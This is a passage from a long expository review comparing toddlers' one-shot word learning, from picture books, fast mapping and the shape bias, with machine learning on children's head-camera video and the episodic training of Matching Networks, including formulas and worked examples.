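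The same gap appears when children learn something other than a name from a book. Khu, Graham and Ganea (2014), in *Learning from picture books*, used a book to show 18- and 21-month-olds how to bring out a hidden property of an unfamiliar object. When given the exact object from the book, the 21-month-olds were more likely than the 18-month-olds to try the action. Teaching the 18-month-olds the object's name beforehand did not help them.

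Much younger infants can link words to objects if the objects are real. In *The Limits of Infants' Early Word Learning*, 29 infants averaging ten months old learned new names for objects after training on one example of each. The experimenters separately tested whether infants extended a name to a new member of the category, because an infant can learn a name for one object without extending it to others.

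None of these tests can show whether a child uses the word too broadly, because the experimenter only asks which of two things is the blicket. A child who thought that every four-legged animal with a long face was a giraffe would still choose correctly between a giraffe and an egg holder. To find out whether the child has the adult meaning, an experimenter would have to include a horse or an okapi. Xu and Tenenbaum's experiments did test how far children extend a word, but they used animals and vehicles of kinds the children already knew.

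### Knowing what a picture is

Learning from a picture book also depends on understanding that a picture stands for something. Zhu, Kilonzo and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Contextual Variability in Children's Early Understanding of Visual Media*, distinguish this understanding of reference from recognition. A child can recognise a truck in a photograph without knowing that the photograph is not itself a small, flat truck. Nine-month-olds try to grasp toys in photographs, which shows that they recognise the toys but gives no sign that they understand reference. By 19 months, children in the same study pointed at the photographs instead.

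The strongest evidence that toddlers understand reference comes from Preissler and Carey (2004). They taught 18- and 24-month-olds the word "whisk" with a small black-and-white line drawing, then offered them the drawing and a real whisk together. If the children had only linked the word with what they saw when they heard it, they should have chosen the drawing. Only one of the 50 children chose the drawing alone. About half chose the real whisk alone, and the rest chose both. The real whisk was large and silver and didn't quite match the drawing in shape, so these toddlers applied the word to an object that looked quite different from the picture they had learned it from.

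But this was not one-shot learning, because the children heard the word with the drawing many times and practised picking the drawing out from two or more pictures. The 2009 experiment used more natural teaching, and 8 of 31 children of the same ages chose only the photograph. Ganea and colleagues suggest that the extra practice may have made the difference. They also suggest that a realistic photograph is a plausible thing to call a blicket, whereas a tiny line drawing is so obviously not a whisk that the child looks for something else the word could mean. Nobody has separated the two explanations, because the experiments differed in both the pictures and the teaching.

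Habit could also explain these results. Zhu and colleagues cite Sloutsky's argument that children have heard most of their words together with real objects, so they lean towards the object when they have to choose between an object and a picture. In both cases, the children bring to the test something they learned earlier, whether an understanding of pictures or a habit about words.

Studying children who grow up with few pictures is one way to check how much that earlier experience matters. In *The Role of Symbol-Based Experience in Early Learning and Transfer From Pictures*, Walker, Walker and Ganea (2013) worked with very young children in a rural Tanzanian village who had no experience of pictures. When the experimenter named a real object, the children learned and generalised in a similar way to Western children. When the experimenter named a photograph in a book, they did significantly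 worse than Western children. The children could evidently learn a word but lacked practice with pictures. The review by Zhu and colleagues treats the Tanzanian study as evidence that the youngest children failed but older ones succeeded, which suggests a delay rather than a lasting difficulty.

This is probably the most direct evidence from children on what the one example contributes. The Tanzanian and Western children got the same sort of lesson, and the outcome varied with what they had seen before it. However, a Tanzanian village and a Western suburb differ in more than access to picture books, and the comparison can't rule out those other differences as the cause.

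Zhu, Pitchik and colleagues looked for an effect of experience with pictures within one region, western Kenya. In a preregistered study, they taught 128 urban and rural toddlers a new word with a cartoon of an unfamiliar object, then offered them the cartoon and the real object. In both areas, 30% of the toddlers chose the object, alone or with the cartoon, and 70% chose only the cartoon. Across the whole sample, toddlers with more experience of pictures did not learn from them any better. An unplanned exploratory analysis did find a link between experience and learning among the urban toddlers.

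An unplanned result in one subgroup is weak evidence, since researchers who look at enough subgroups will find a link in one of them by chance. The failure to find an overall link is not strong evidence against an effect of experience either. If none of the toddlers had seen many pictures, the differences between them may have been too small to matter. The Kenyan 30% is also not directly comparable with the 75% or so in Ganea and colleagues' experiment, because the Western toddlers saw photographs and the Kenyan toddlers saw cartoons, which are harder for young children everywhere.

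The gap between objects and pictures narrows in older children. In *Investigating children's performance on object- and picture-based vocabulary assessments in global contexts*, Zhu, Kilonzo and colleagues tested a different group of 128 children, aged three to seven, in the Kenyan city of Kisumu. The children had to find things whose names they might already know, such as a toothbrush, among four objects or four pictures. They did equally well with real objects, photographs and cartoons but worse with line drawings, though three items (a book, a button and a fork) accounted for much of that difference. Almost all of the children had been to daycare or school. In earlier work in Mombasa by some of the same researchers, children aged two to seven in their first month of school did better with objects than with cartoons, while American two- and three-year-olds did equally well with both. These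 tests use familiar words, so they measure how well children recognise pictures, not how well they learn from them.

How much experience a child needs is still unclear. In 1962, Hochberg and Brooks reported that they had kept their own child away from pictures until 19 months, and that he could then name the objects in photographs and line drawings on first seeing them. But Zhu and colleagues' review recounts the memoir of a Maasai man from rural Tanzania who, on first seeing a line drawing at school, saw only scratches on a page. Each report concerns one person, and Hochberg and Brooks tested their child on familiar things. A child might recognise a dog in a first photograph but not realise that a word taught with a picture of an unfamiliar object also names the real object.

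### Remembering the word after a week

Most of the experiments above tested the word within the same session. Research on memory for new words has developed largely separately. It began in 1978, when Carey and Bartlett gave the word "chromium" an invented meaning and had an adult ask three-year-olds, in the ordinary course of the day, to "Bring me the *chromium* one. Not the red one, the *chromium* one." According to the review *Remembering New Words* (Wojcik, 2013), 8 of 19 children could find the chromium item among nine objects seven to ten days later.

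Guessing would give about two correct answers out of 19, so this is a real effect. By the formula above, it implies that about 35% of the children knew the word. After another ten weeks the children heard it twice more, and a week or so later 10 of 19 chose correctly. The study gave rise to the term *fast mapping*, a child's first link between a new word and what it refers to after one or a few exposures. More than half of the children couldn't find the chromium object after a week, though later writers often cite the study as proof that children learn words from a single hearing.

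The adult's request also gave a large hint. From "not the red one", the children could tell that the new word named a colour other than red. Three-year-olds already know that things have colours and that colours have names, so they only had to add one name to a system they knew. A child seeing a giraffe for the first time has less information, although knowing that animals come in named kinds would help in a similar way.

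In 1997, Markson and Bloom tested whether this kind of memory is special to words. They taught three- and four-year-olds and adults a new name for one unfamiliar object, and told them that another was a gift to the experimenter from her uncle. Up to a month later, the participants remembered the fact about as well as the name, but they were much worse at remembering which object had a sticker on it. Children therefore seem to learn words quickly by using memory abilities they also use for other information about objects, which makes it less surprising that they forget these words in the ordinary way.

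Horst and Samuelson (2008), in *Fast mapping but poor retention by 24-month-old infants*, tested separately whether two-year-olds could choose the right object for a new name and whether they remembered the name later. On each trial, they showed a child some familiar objects and an unfamiliar one, and asked for something by a new name. For example, a child who sees a cup, a ball and a strange gadget and hears "Where's the cheem?" can work out that the cheem is the gadget, because the child knows what cups and balls are called. The two-year-olds did this very well. When Horst and Samuelson tested them on the new names five minutes later, this time with objects that were all about equally familiar, the children remembered very little.

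A child can choose by elimination using the names they already know, without storing anything about the gadget. In many earlier studies, researchers had mistaken this skill for learning. They had also made their memory tests easy, as Wojcik points out, by setting the new object among several familiar ones. A child who has forgotten the name can still pass such a test by choosing the unfamiliar object.

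The N-way tests of machine learning resemble the choosing stage, since the program answers with the support set still available. It would therefore be unfair to compare a program's score with a child's memory after a week, when the child has to answer without the example. Comparing the score with a child's choice by elimination would also be unfair, because the child already knows the names of the other objects and the program doesn't.

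### What makes a new word last

In one of Horst and Samuelson's experiments, the adult also pointed out the right object and named it after the child had chosen, which psychologists call ostensive naming. The children then remembered the first four names they had heard. A parent who points at a picture and says "giraffe" is naming it in the same way, so the giraffe example is a favourable case. The poor memory in the other experiments applies mainly to words that children work out for themselves.

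Ostensive naming may help for several reasons. Horst and Samuelson argued that it sets the object apart from its competitors as the child hears its name. *Prior Exposure and Toddlers' Sleep-Related Memory for Novel Words* describes a test based on this idea, in which the right object moved up the screen, away from the others, while 40 toddlers heard its name again. But ostensive naming also exposes the child to the word once more, and repetition alone could improve memory.

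Children soon forget a new word even when the object is named for them directly. Wojcik describes an experiment in which Vlach and Sandhofer taught three-year-olds an explicitly labelled new word and tested them after different delays, making sure that the other objects to choose from were equally new. About 70% of the children chose the right object straight after the lesson, just over 30% a week later, and just over 10% after a month. Some of those children must have chosen correctly by luck, so the share who remembered the word after a month may be close to zero.

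Vlach and Sandhofer then gave other children more support during the lesson. The experimenter shook the object to make it more noticeable, said the name several times and got the child to say it. After a month, just over 60% of these children still knew the word, a large improvement for perhaps a minute of extra teaching. The experiment combined all three kinds of help, so it's unclear which mattered most. Parents reading a picture book often give similar help by pointing, repeating the word and asking the child to say it, so it would be misleading to call this a single exposure even if the book has only one picture of a giraffe.

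Age also matters, but the results do not show a simple improvement with age. *Mine, Mine, Mine*, a study of memory in three-year-olds, summarises earlier work in which two-year-olds did poorly with four new words unless an adult named the objects directly, while three-year-olds with extra support remembered words for up to a week. Wojcik also cites an experiment by Woodward and colleagues in which infants of 13 and 18 months understood a directly named word after 24 hours. These younger children seem to have done better than Horst and Samuelson's two-year-olds, but the lessons and tests were different. Most of the tests with one-year-olds were easier because the other objects to choose from were familiar.

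Very young children can remember things for a long time in other settings. Wojcik reviews experiments in which Rovee-Collier and colleagues tied a ribbon from an infant's foot to a mobile above the crib, and the infant learned to kick to move it. Older infants learned to press a button that moved a toy train. Two-month-olds still responded to the mobile a day later, six-month-olds did so after two weeks, and 18-month-olds remembered the train after 13 weeks. These infants had practised an action and been rewarded each time, which is far more experience than hearing a word. Their results suggest that toddlers forget words because the initial link between word and object is weak, rather than because they can't remember anything for a month.

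What the child learns about the object also affects the strength of that link. Booth taught three-year-olds six new words, describing what half of the objects could cause to happen and giving another kind of fact about the rest. A few minutes later, the children knew both sets of words equally well. After 6 to 15 days, they understood only the words for the objects with causal descriptions. For the giraffe, this would suggest that "it uses its long neck to reach the leaves" may help a child remember the word more than "it has brown patches". The difference appeared only after the delay, which is a reason to be careful with the many studies that use only immediate tests.

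Sleep may also help. *Prior Exposure and Toddlers' Sleep-Related Memory for Novel Words* follows up an experiment by Axelsson and colleagues in which toddlers' memory for words they had worked out by elimination stayed the same after a nap. In other studies, sleep typically improved memory. The toddlers in Axelsson's experiment may not have improved because they had learned the words too weakly for sleep to strengthen them.

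### A picture, a new example and a delay

A child who learns "giraffe" from a book and uses it at the zoo has to remember the word after a delay and apply it to a new example. Researchers have rarely tested both together. Wojcik notes that most studies of word learning test children only immediately after the lesson.

In the 2009 experiment, about 72% of two-year-olds seemed able to extend a word from a photograph to a differently coloured object. In Vlach and Sandhofer's experiment, between 10% and 60% of three-year-olds still knew a new word after a month, depending on how the adult had taught it. If the two abilities were independent, a child's chance of doing both would be very roughly 7% to 43%. The figures come from different ages and kinds of lesson, and they don't show how children would do if the alternatives included a horse or an okapi.

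Independence is probably too generous an assumption. Simcock and Dooley (2007), in *Generalization of Learning From Picture Books to Novel Test Conditions*, taught toddlers a sequence of actions from a picture book and then gave them real objects to see whether they would copy it. The 18-month-olds copied it only when both the objects and the setting matched the book. The 24-month-olds copied it even when both had changed, and they could also copy it after a delay if nothing had changed. But they failed when the delay was combined with the changes. The lesson was about actions, though, which may be easier or harder to remember than a name.

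Older children do better with books, at least over short periods. *Mine, Mine, Mine* cites a study in which three-year-olds remembered two new words from a storybook after two and a half hours and again after 24 hours. These delays are much shorter than a month, but a child of three or four who hears "giraffe" on Saturday could well remember it at the zoo on Sunday.

*The Baby Books Project* (Shinskey, Ricketts and Muhinyi, 2026), a British study, tested the effects of reading a picture book repeatedly, as parents usually do. It began with a laboratory session in which a researcher read a book of jungle animals to 48 infants aged 14 to 20 months. She taught them "mip" as the name of one animal, saying it 12 times, and then tested the word with photographs, a drawing, a small model and a soft toy. The half of the infants whose book had textures to touch were less likely to learn the word.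 According to Royal Holloway's *UK study reveals insights into how touch-and-feel books affect infants' learning* (2025), the textures may have distracted them.

Shinskey and colleagues then ran a trial in the homes of 135 families with 16-month-olds. Parents read a book about clothes three times a week for six weeks, and the book taught four unfamiliar words: "apron", "veil", "tutu" and "cape". The tests included a real garment in a different colour from the one in the book, a kind of change that 15- and 18-month-olds had failed to handle after one session in 2009. By the parents' reports, infants in every reading group learned more of the words than those in the control group. In the direct tests, most of the reading groups beat the control group, but infants who had drawings with textures did not. Photographs worked no better than drawings. Textures had hindered learning in the laboratory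 but seemed to help slightly at home, perhaps because they kept the infants interested over many readings.

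## How much a child has already learned before the one example

The toddlers in the picture-book experiments had spent more than a year looking at things before an adult taught them "blicket" or "mip". Vinyals and colleagues' phrase "very little supervision" fairly describes the labels such children get, but it leaves out all this unlabelled experience, which can be roughly estimated.

### A rough count of glances

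Suppose a child is awake for ten hours a day, and that the child's eyes make three fixations a second. (A fixation is the short rest between one eye movement and the next.) Over two years that gives

10 × 365 × 2 = 7,300 hours ≈ 26 million seconds

26 million × 3 ≈ 79 million fixations

ImageNet has 1.28 million training photographs, so the two-year-old has had about sixty glances for every picture in it.

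This count overstates how many different images a child sees, because most glances show almost the same thing as the one before. In *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness*, Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann (2022) therefore also make stricter counts, which treat only one fixation in 3, 24 or 60 as a new image. These give the two-year-old 26 million, 3.3 million and 1.3 million images, so even the strictest count is about the size of ImageNet.

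Labels are harder to count. Children hear between 2 and 7 million words a year, according to estimates in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (Vong, Wang and colleagues, 2024). The paper's own data are 61 hours of video from a camera on one child's head, with about 225,000 words of speech. They include 481 examples of the word "ball", or about two in every thousand words. If that proportion held for everything the child heard, the child would have heard "ball" between 9,000 and 30,000 times by the age of two. This is a crude extrapolation from one family, but it suggests that children learn their first words from far more than one example each. They usually learn "giraffe" later, when they already know many such words.

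### Two hours of training that changed what one example taught

To show that earlier experience helps, and not just that children have a lot of it, researchers have to change what children learn beforehand and then give them all the same single example. Smith, Jones and colleagues (2002), in *Object Name Learning Provides On-the-Job Training for Attention*, did this with 17-month-olds, who don't yet reliably extend a new name to things of the same shape.

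In the first experiment, eight children came to the laboratory once a week for seven weeks and played with four pairs of made-up objects. The objects in a pair had the same shape but differed in size, colour and texture. An experimenter gave each pair a name, such as "zup" or "dax", and used it at least ten times for each object while the child played with the pair for five minutes. Halfway through the five minutes, she showed the child an object of a different shape and said that it was not a zup. Each child got about 140 minutes of training in total. Another eight children got no training.

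In week eight, the experimenter held up one of the training objects, named it, and asked the child to find another one among three new objects. One matched the training object in shape, one in colour and one in texture. In week nine, she repeated the test with objects and names that were new to all the children, which made it very close to one-shot learning.

In week nine, the untrained children chose the object with the same shape 34% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing, and the trained children chose it 70% of the time. After the correction for guessing used in the egg-holder experiments, about 55% of the trained children's choices came from a preference for shape, compared with about 1% of the untrained children's. Both groups had the same single example, so the difference came from what the trained children had learned before it.

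The training also seems to have affected learning at home. Parents filled in a checklist of the words their children said, before the training and again in week eight. The trained children gained 41 object names on average and the untrained children 14. Both groups had started with fewer than 20. The two groups made similar progress on other kinds of words.

Parents who had watched the training might have gone home and copied it, so Smith and colleagues ran a second experiment with 24 new children in three groups of eight. Parents in every group attended all six weekly sessions. One group got the original training. Another played with the same objects but never heard names for them. The last group heard names as often as the first, but two of their categories were based on colour and two on texture.

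| Training | Extended what they had been trained on | Used shape for a new name and a new object |
|---|---|---|
| Names for objects of the same shape | 66% | 65% |
| Objects of the same shape, no names | 62% | 32% |
| Names for objects of the same colour or texture | 67% | 34% |

All three groups learned which property mattered for the training objects. Only the children who had learned names for same-shaped things applied the preference for shape to new names, and their parents reported faster growth in object vocabulary than parents in the other two groups.

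The result clearly illustrates Baxter's idea that a learner can acquire its inductive bias from other tasks. It also explains how a toddler could ignore the grass and the colour of the page and generalise "giraffe" by its outline. But the groups were tiny, and the vocabulary figures rely on parents' reports. Two hours of play probably doesn't always add 27 words to a toddler's vocabulary, so the size of that effect needs a larger test. Smith and colleagues also acknowledge that the categories were unusually tidy, since ordinary nouns don't follow shape perfectly.

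### Networks that see what a child saw

Smith's training used names, but most of the 79 million glances come without any. Researchers can't deprive a child of those glances to measure their effect, so they can instead train a neural network on video from cameras worn by children. The video comes mainly from two collections. SAYCam has nearly 500 hours from three children, known as S, A and Y, recorded between the ages of about six months and two and a half years. BabyView has more than 860 hours from over 30 children.

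Orhan and Lake (2023), in *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases*, trained networks on the video without speech or labels, using 137 to 194 hours from each child. Their best method trains a network to give similar embeddings to altered versions of the same frame, such as two different crops. They then froze the network and tested the embeddings on nine tasks, including recognising objects and places and marking out objects in a picture. They used labels only at this stage, either to compare pictures directly or to fit a single final layer.

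On average, the networks trained on one child's video scored 65% to 70% as high as the same network trained on all of ImageNet, while an untrained network scored 19% as high. The three children's networks had similar scores, although the children lived in different homes, and did about as well as a network trained on a tenth of ImageNet. Categories such as dogs, birds, vehicles and food formed clusters in the embedding, although the network was trained without labels. Unlabelled video can therefore supply a good part of the sense of similarity that one-shot learning needs.

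However, the embeddings responded more to the background of a picture than embeddings from ImageNet did. A network like this might represent a giraffe on a savannah and one in a zoo enclosure as less alike than they are, and one labelled picture can't correct that.

Vong and colleagues added words. Their 61 hours came from child S, aged 6 to 25 months, and provided 600,000 frames with 37,500 things that people said. They trained one network to turn a frame into an embedding v and another to turn an utterance into an embedding u. Training pulls together the frame and the utterance that occurred at the same moment and pushes apart the ones that didn't. For a batch of N pairs, the error to reduce is

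L = −(1/N) Σᵢ log [ exp(vᵢ·uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(vᵢ·uⱼ/τ) ]

where τ is a constant that controls how sharply the network separates good matches from bad ones. The fraction is close to 1 when frame i matches its own utterance much better than it matches any other. A second term does the same starting from the utterances. The network gets no list of objects and no rule about what words can mean.

Vong and colleagues tested the model by giving it a word and four pictures, one of which matched the word. On 22 common categories from the child's own videos, the model chose correctly 61.6% of the time, where guessing gives 25%. When they shuffled the utterances before training, so that speech no longer matched the frames, the score dropped to 26.7%. CLIP, a similar model trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the web, scored 66.7%, so some of these frames must be hard for any model. But on 64 kinds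 of object photographed against a white background, which is closer to the experiments with infants, the model trained on the child's video scored only 34.7% and CLIP scored 99.4%.

Some of the model's errors came from the child's experiences. For example, people around the child mostly said "hand" while the child was playing with sand, so the model associated the word with sand.

Vong and colleagues also fitted a simple classifier to the same frames with category labels, varying the number of labels to measure how much each one helped. One direct label helped at least as much as seven examples of a word in ordinary speech. They concluded that a model can learn many early words from between ten and a hundred natural examples, which is more than one but far fewer than ImageNet provides for each class.

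Vong and Lake (2025), in *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning*, repeated the work with all three children, using speech recognition software to transcribe the recordings. They tested each model on 41 categories from the same child's videos. The table gives these scores and the earlier ones, along with each score corrected for guessing.

| Training video | Test | Score | Guessing | Implied share known |
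|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child S, 61 hours | 22 categories from the child's videos | 61.6% | 25% | 49% |
| Child S, 61 hours | 64 objects on a white background | 34.7% | 25% | 13% |
| Child S, all video | 41 categories from the child's videos | 51% | 25% | 35% |
| Child Y, all video | 41 categories from the child's videos | 49% | 25% | 32% |
| Child A, all video | 41 categories from the child's videos | 43% | 25% | 24% |

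Child A's model probably did worst because A's parents often talked to each other about things the camera couldn't see. More video of child S helped only a little. S's model scored 63.2% on the 22 categories after training on about three and a half times as much material as the original model.

A harder test gave a much worse result. *EgoBabyVLM* (Lin, Rust and colleagues, 2026) trained two kinds of model on 863 hours of BabyView and tested them on about 3,700 two-option questions covering nouns, adjectives and sentence structure, with words ranging from common to rare. The models scored 53.6% and 50.5%, where guessing gives 50%. The same models scored 66.5% and 61.9% after training on a similar amount of captioned photographs.

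Lin and colleagues explain this by the loose match between what children hear and what they see. They used CLIP to rate how well each utterance matched its frame, then compared these ratings with those for randomly shuffled pairs. Their measure is 0 when the true pairs look no better matched than the random ones and 1 when the two sets of ratings never overlap. Captioned photographs scored 0.916 and the children's video scored 0.012. CLIP learned from captions, so it may miss some of the ways in which speech relates to what a child sees, such as talk about something that has just left the room. But a second model, whose training also included video, gave similar results.

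The difference from Vong and colleagues' 61.6% probably comes from the tests. A model that has learned "crib" from one child's house can recognise that same crib again. Lin and colleagues mixed many households and also tested rare words.

Children of 18 to 24 months understand about 300 words on average, so the models clearly fall far short of a child. But the models have also had much less to learn from. The 61 hours are about 1% of child S's waking time over those months, and even BabyView is only 12% of 7,300 hours. The models learn from still frames and text, and they can't point, grab a toy or follow a parent's gaze. These disadvantages make their failures hard to interpret and their successes more informative.

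One success concerns objects rather than words. In *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) trained a network on 868 hours of BabyView to predict a video frame from an earlier frame and a tenth of the new one. Because the earlier frame shows what things look like, the few new patches mainly show how they have moved. To find which parts of a scene belong to one object, Aw and colleagues shift a single patch and see which other pixels the network predicts will move with it. At outlining objects, their model rivalled some systems trained on labelled pictures. It also judged which of two points was farther away with over 90% accuracy. A version trained on 132 hours from one child did about as well on most tests.

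Aw and colleagues don't address how a child learns named categories. But a learner that already sees the giraffe as one solid thing, separate from the tree behind it, has fewer possible meanings to consider when it hears the name.

### How many pictures a child needs

Huber and colleagues estimated visual experience to ask whether children recognise objects well simply because they have seen so many. They tested 146 children aged 4 to 15 and nine adults. Each picture appeared for 0.3 seconds, and the participant then pointed to one of 16 categories, such as bear, clock or elephant. In two of the three experiments, the researchers distorted the pictures with increasing amounts of speckle or blur.

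The youngest group, aged four to six, knew fewer of the categories. They recognised 36% of undistorted clocks, while adults recognised 97%. But distortion lowered their accuracy about as little as it lowered adults', relative to each group's scores on undistorted pictures. They also did better on distorted pictures than networks trained on ImageNet did.

Huber and colleagues estimate that a five-year-old has made about 254 million fixations, or seen between 4 and 85 million images on the stricter counts. Their figure for waking time works out to nearly 15 hours a day, which looks too high for children this young, so the true numbers are probably lower. Two networks trained on ImageNet had processed 95 million and 115 million pictures, counting repeats, and were 15% to 30% less accurate on distorted pictures. When Huber and colleagues counted repeats, the only network that matched teenagers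 had processed 7.2 billion pictures. A 14-year-old has made about 780 million fixations, so the network needed roughly nine times as many images even if every fixation counts as a new one.

The size of the gap depends on how one counts pictures. One network, trained on 14 million different pictures shown 30 times each, matched children of six or seven if repeats don't count for the network and each waking second counts as one picture for the child. But the networks had a label of some kind for each picture and the children had very few, so the comparison still strongly favours the children.

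Children and networks also relied on different cues. When a picture combined the shape of a cat with the texture of elephant skin, children aged four to six went by shape in 88% of the cases where they chose either the cat or the elephant. The two ImageNet networks went by shape in 8% and 26%, and the best of the larger networks in 57%. Smith's toddlers learned to extend a new name by shape, which isn't quite the same as recognising a familiar cat by its shape. But attending to shape clearly helps a learner recognise a living giraffe from a drawing of one.

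This experiment used familiar categories, so it measures what children already know before they hear a new word and doesn't directly test how they learn the word. Since the youngest participants were four, it also can't separate what children learned in those four years from what they were born with.

### Born with it or learned early

Everyone in the debate over innate structure agrees that a child has some preparation before seeing a giraffe for the first time. They disagree about where that preparation comes from and whether engineers should build something similar into machines by hand.

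In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017), Lake, Ullman, Tenenbaum and Gershman argue that infants have "start-up software" very early in life. It includes an intuitive physics, such as the expectation that objects keep existing and move as wholes, and an intuitive psychology, which treats people as having goals. They say this knowledge helps people build causal models of the world and combine known parts into new concepts, and so learn from very few examples. They take no position on whether infants are born with the start-up software or learn it in their first months, but claim that machines need it either way.

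Botvinick and colleagues at DeepMind replied that they agreed with the list of ingredients but wanted machines to learn them, with as little hand engineering as possible. This was mainly because engineers can write down a formal model of pen strokes or falling blocks, but have no such model for most of the real world. Davis and Marcus thought the paper underestimated how much people know, and doubted that causal models of how a scene came about could cover it. For example, a person can tell that water will stay in a sealed bottle, however someone shakes it, without working out how the water moves.

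In *A Critique of Pure Learning* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador makes the strongest case that much of what looks like fast learning in animals depends on wiring that evolution has selected over a very long time. Many animals are competent almost from birth, like a foal that walks within hours, and they can't have learned this from experience. If he is right, a child's two years of experience are comparable to only the last stage of a network's training, after an enormous amount of earlier training on other things.

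His argument also limits what can be innate. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, each worth at most 2 bits, or 6 billion bits in all. The brain has around 10¹⁴ connections, and specifying where each one goes takes about 37 bits, or 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits in all. The genome is therefore about 600,000 times too small to list the connections and can only hold compact rules for wiring a brain. Those rules could include a tendency to group things that move together, but hardly knowledge about thousands of kinds of object.

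The papers agree more than their titles suggest. Aw and colleagues take a middle position, in which the architecture, the learning rule and a few short procedures for reading out answers are innate and the content comes from experience. Orhan and Lake give learning a larger role. They suggest that an inborn ability to pick out objects may be unnecessary, but they acknowledge that their networks pick out objects imperfectly and that the brain may need more help to learn than a network does.

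The most direct way to separate innate bias from early learning is to test a learner before it has had the experience. This is nearly impossible with human infants for anything as complex as naming, but it is possible with animals. In experiments by Justin Wood, newly hatched chicks spent their first week in a chamber where the only object they could see was a virtual one on a screen. They could then recognise it from angles they had never seen. Since they had seen no other objects, they can't have got this ability from seeing thousands of them. Chicks differ from children, though, and they are born ready to follow the first thing that moves.

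Smith and colleagues instead changed toddlers' experience to see whether the bias changed with it. They showed that toddlers can learn to extend names by shape, and concluded that constraints built in from birth may not be needed. But all the children who learned a general rule learned one about shape, and the study had no group that heard names only for things of the same colour. If children in such a group learned to extend new names by colour just as readily, the preference for shape would be a product of experience. If they found it much harder, toddlers probably start with a leaning towards shape that the training only strengthened.

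This test is cleaner with networks, because researchers can hold the experience fixed and change only the built-in structure. Aw and colleagues did so by hiding equal parts of both frames during training instead of showing the first one whole, and performance fell substantially. Silva, Gebreselasie and colleagues (2026), in *Objects Before Words*, gave a word-learning model a built-in tendency to look for objects before matching them with speech. On a 15-category version of the test on child S's videos, it scored 2.6 points higher than Vong and colleagues' model. Both results show that some built-in structure helps a network learn more from limited experience, but not that infants have that structure.

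Training a network without such structure on a child's full amount of experience would be more informative. If the network succeeded, the bias would be learnable from what a child sees, although children might still be born with it. If it failed on all 7,300 hours, that would count against pure learning more than a failure on 61 hours does, but the learning method could still be at fault. To test the giraffe case, the experimenter would then have to show the network one labelled picture of an animal it had never seen. None of these child-video experiments did that. The closest is one of Orhan and Lake's tests, which used about eight labelled pictures of each of 240 kinds of object.

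## The 2016 experiments: how Matching Networks worked and what they were trained on

Unlike the networks trained on children's video, Matching Networks had to learn each new class from one labelled picture. But they did this only after training on tens of thousands of labelled pictures of other things, which children mostly don't have.

Vinyals and colleagues combined a neural network with a nearest-neighbour program. The network slowly learns a measure of similarity from other classes, and the program then adds each new class by storing one picture of it.

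### From five stored pictures to an answer

Suppose the support set has one picture each of a giraffe, an okapi, a camel, a moose and a tapir, and the query is a photograph of another giraffe. A network g turns each support picture into an embedding, and a network f does the same for the query. The two can be the same network.

The program then measures the cosine similarity c between the query's embedding and each stored one. If each list of numbers is an arrow in space, c is the cosine of the angle between two arrows: 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. A softmax turns the similarities into weights that add up to 1, by raising e to the power of each similarity and dividing by the total:

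a(x̂, xᵢ) = exp[c(f(x̂), g(xᵢ))] / Σⱼ exp[c(f(x̂), g(xⱼ))]

Here x̂ is the query and xᵢ is the i-th stored picture. The last step adds up the labels with these weights:

P(ŷ | x̂, S) = Σᵢ a(x̂, xᵢ) · yᵢ

S is the support set, and yᵢ is a list with a 1 for the class of picture i and a 0 for every other class. The sum therefore gives each class the total weight of its own pictures. With invented similarities, the calculation looks like this:

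| Stored picture | Cosine similarity | e to that power | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| giraffe | 0.9 | 2.46 | 0.33 |
| okapi | 0.5 | 1.65 | 0.22 |
| camel | 0.3 | 1.35 | 0.18 |
| moose | 0.1 | 1.11 | 0.15 |
| tapir | −0.2 | 0.82 | 0.11 |

The program's answer is "giraffe", with a probability of 0.33. With one example per class, the answer is always the label of the most similar picture, so the softmax can change it only when a class has more examples. If the second and third pictures had both shown okapis, their weights would have added up to 0.41, and the answer would have been "okapi" even though the closest picture was a giraffe.

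A similarity of 0.9 gives a probability of only 0.33 because a cosine can't go above 1 or below −1, which limits the right picture's weight to 65% in a 5-way task and 28% in a 20-way task. In *TADAM*, Oreshkin, Rodriguez and Lacoste fixed this by multiplying the similarities by a number that the network learns. With a multiplier of 10, the giraffe's weight would be 0.98. The answer would be the same, but the training would differ, because a large multiplier mainly pushes away the wrong class most likely to be confused with the right one, while a small one pushes all the wrong classes away about equally. On tasks with five examples per class, the change improved accuracy by up to 14 points for some measures of similarity. Some of the weakness of Matching Networks on photographs may therefore come from the lack of a multiplier rather than from any limit on what can be learned from one example.

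### Letting the stored pictures affect one another

The basic version embeds each picture in the support set without regard to the others. But the features that help tell a giraffe from an okapi are not the same as those that help tell a giraffe from a truck. Vinyals and colleagues therefore added "full context embeddings", in which the whole support set can change how the network embeds each picture.

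For the stored pictures they used an LSTM, a type of network that reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a running memory. One pass goes through the support set forwards and another backwards, and the program adds both outputs to the original embedding:

g(xᵢ, S) = g′(xᵢ) + uᵢ + vᵢ

where g′(xᵢ) is the original embedding, uᵢ is the output of the forward pass and vᵢ that of the backward pass. For the query, a second LSTM works in several rounds. In each round it compares the current version of the query with all the stored embeddings, takes their average weighted by similarity, and uses that average to revise the query.

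An LSTM reads its input in order, but a support set has no order, and Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, object that this design imposes an arbitrary one. The evidence that the design helps with one example is also mixed. It made no difference on handwritten characters. On a set of photographs it raised 1-shot accuracy from 41.2% to 44.2%, or from 42.4% to 46.6% when the program also adjusted its weights on the support set. But Snell and colleagues quote a later run by Sachin Ravi and Hugo Larochelle on a different choice of classes, in which the two versions scored 43.4% and 43.6%, with a margin of error of about 0.8 points. In that run the design helped only with five examples per class, raising accuracy by about four points.

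### Training by episodes

The weights of f and g come from ordinary gradient descent, and only the exercises are unusual. For each training step, the program picks a few classes from the background set, say cats, trucks, pianos, wolves and lemons. It takes one labelled picture of each as the support set and a batch of further pictures of the same classes as queries. It classifies the queries using the support set and adjusts the weights to make the right labels more probable. Then it drops those five classes and draws another set. One such small task is an episode, and the objective over all of them is

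θ = argmax E_{L∼T} [ E_{S∼L, B∼L} [ Σ_{(x,y)∈B} log P_θ(y | x, S) ] ]

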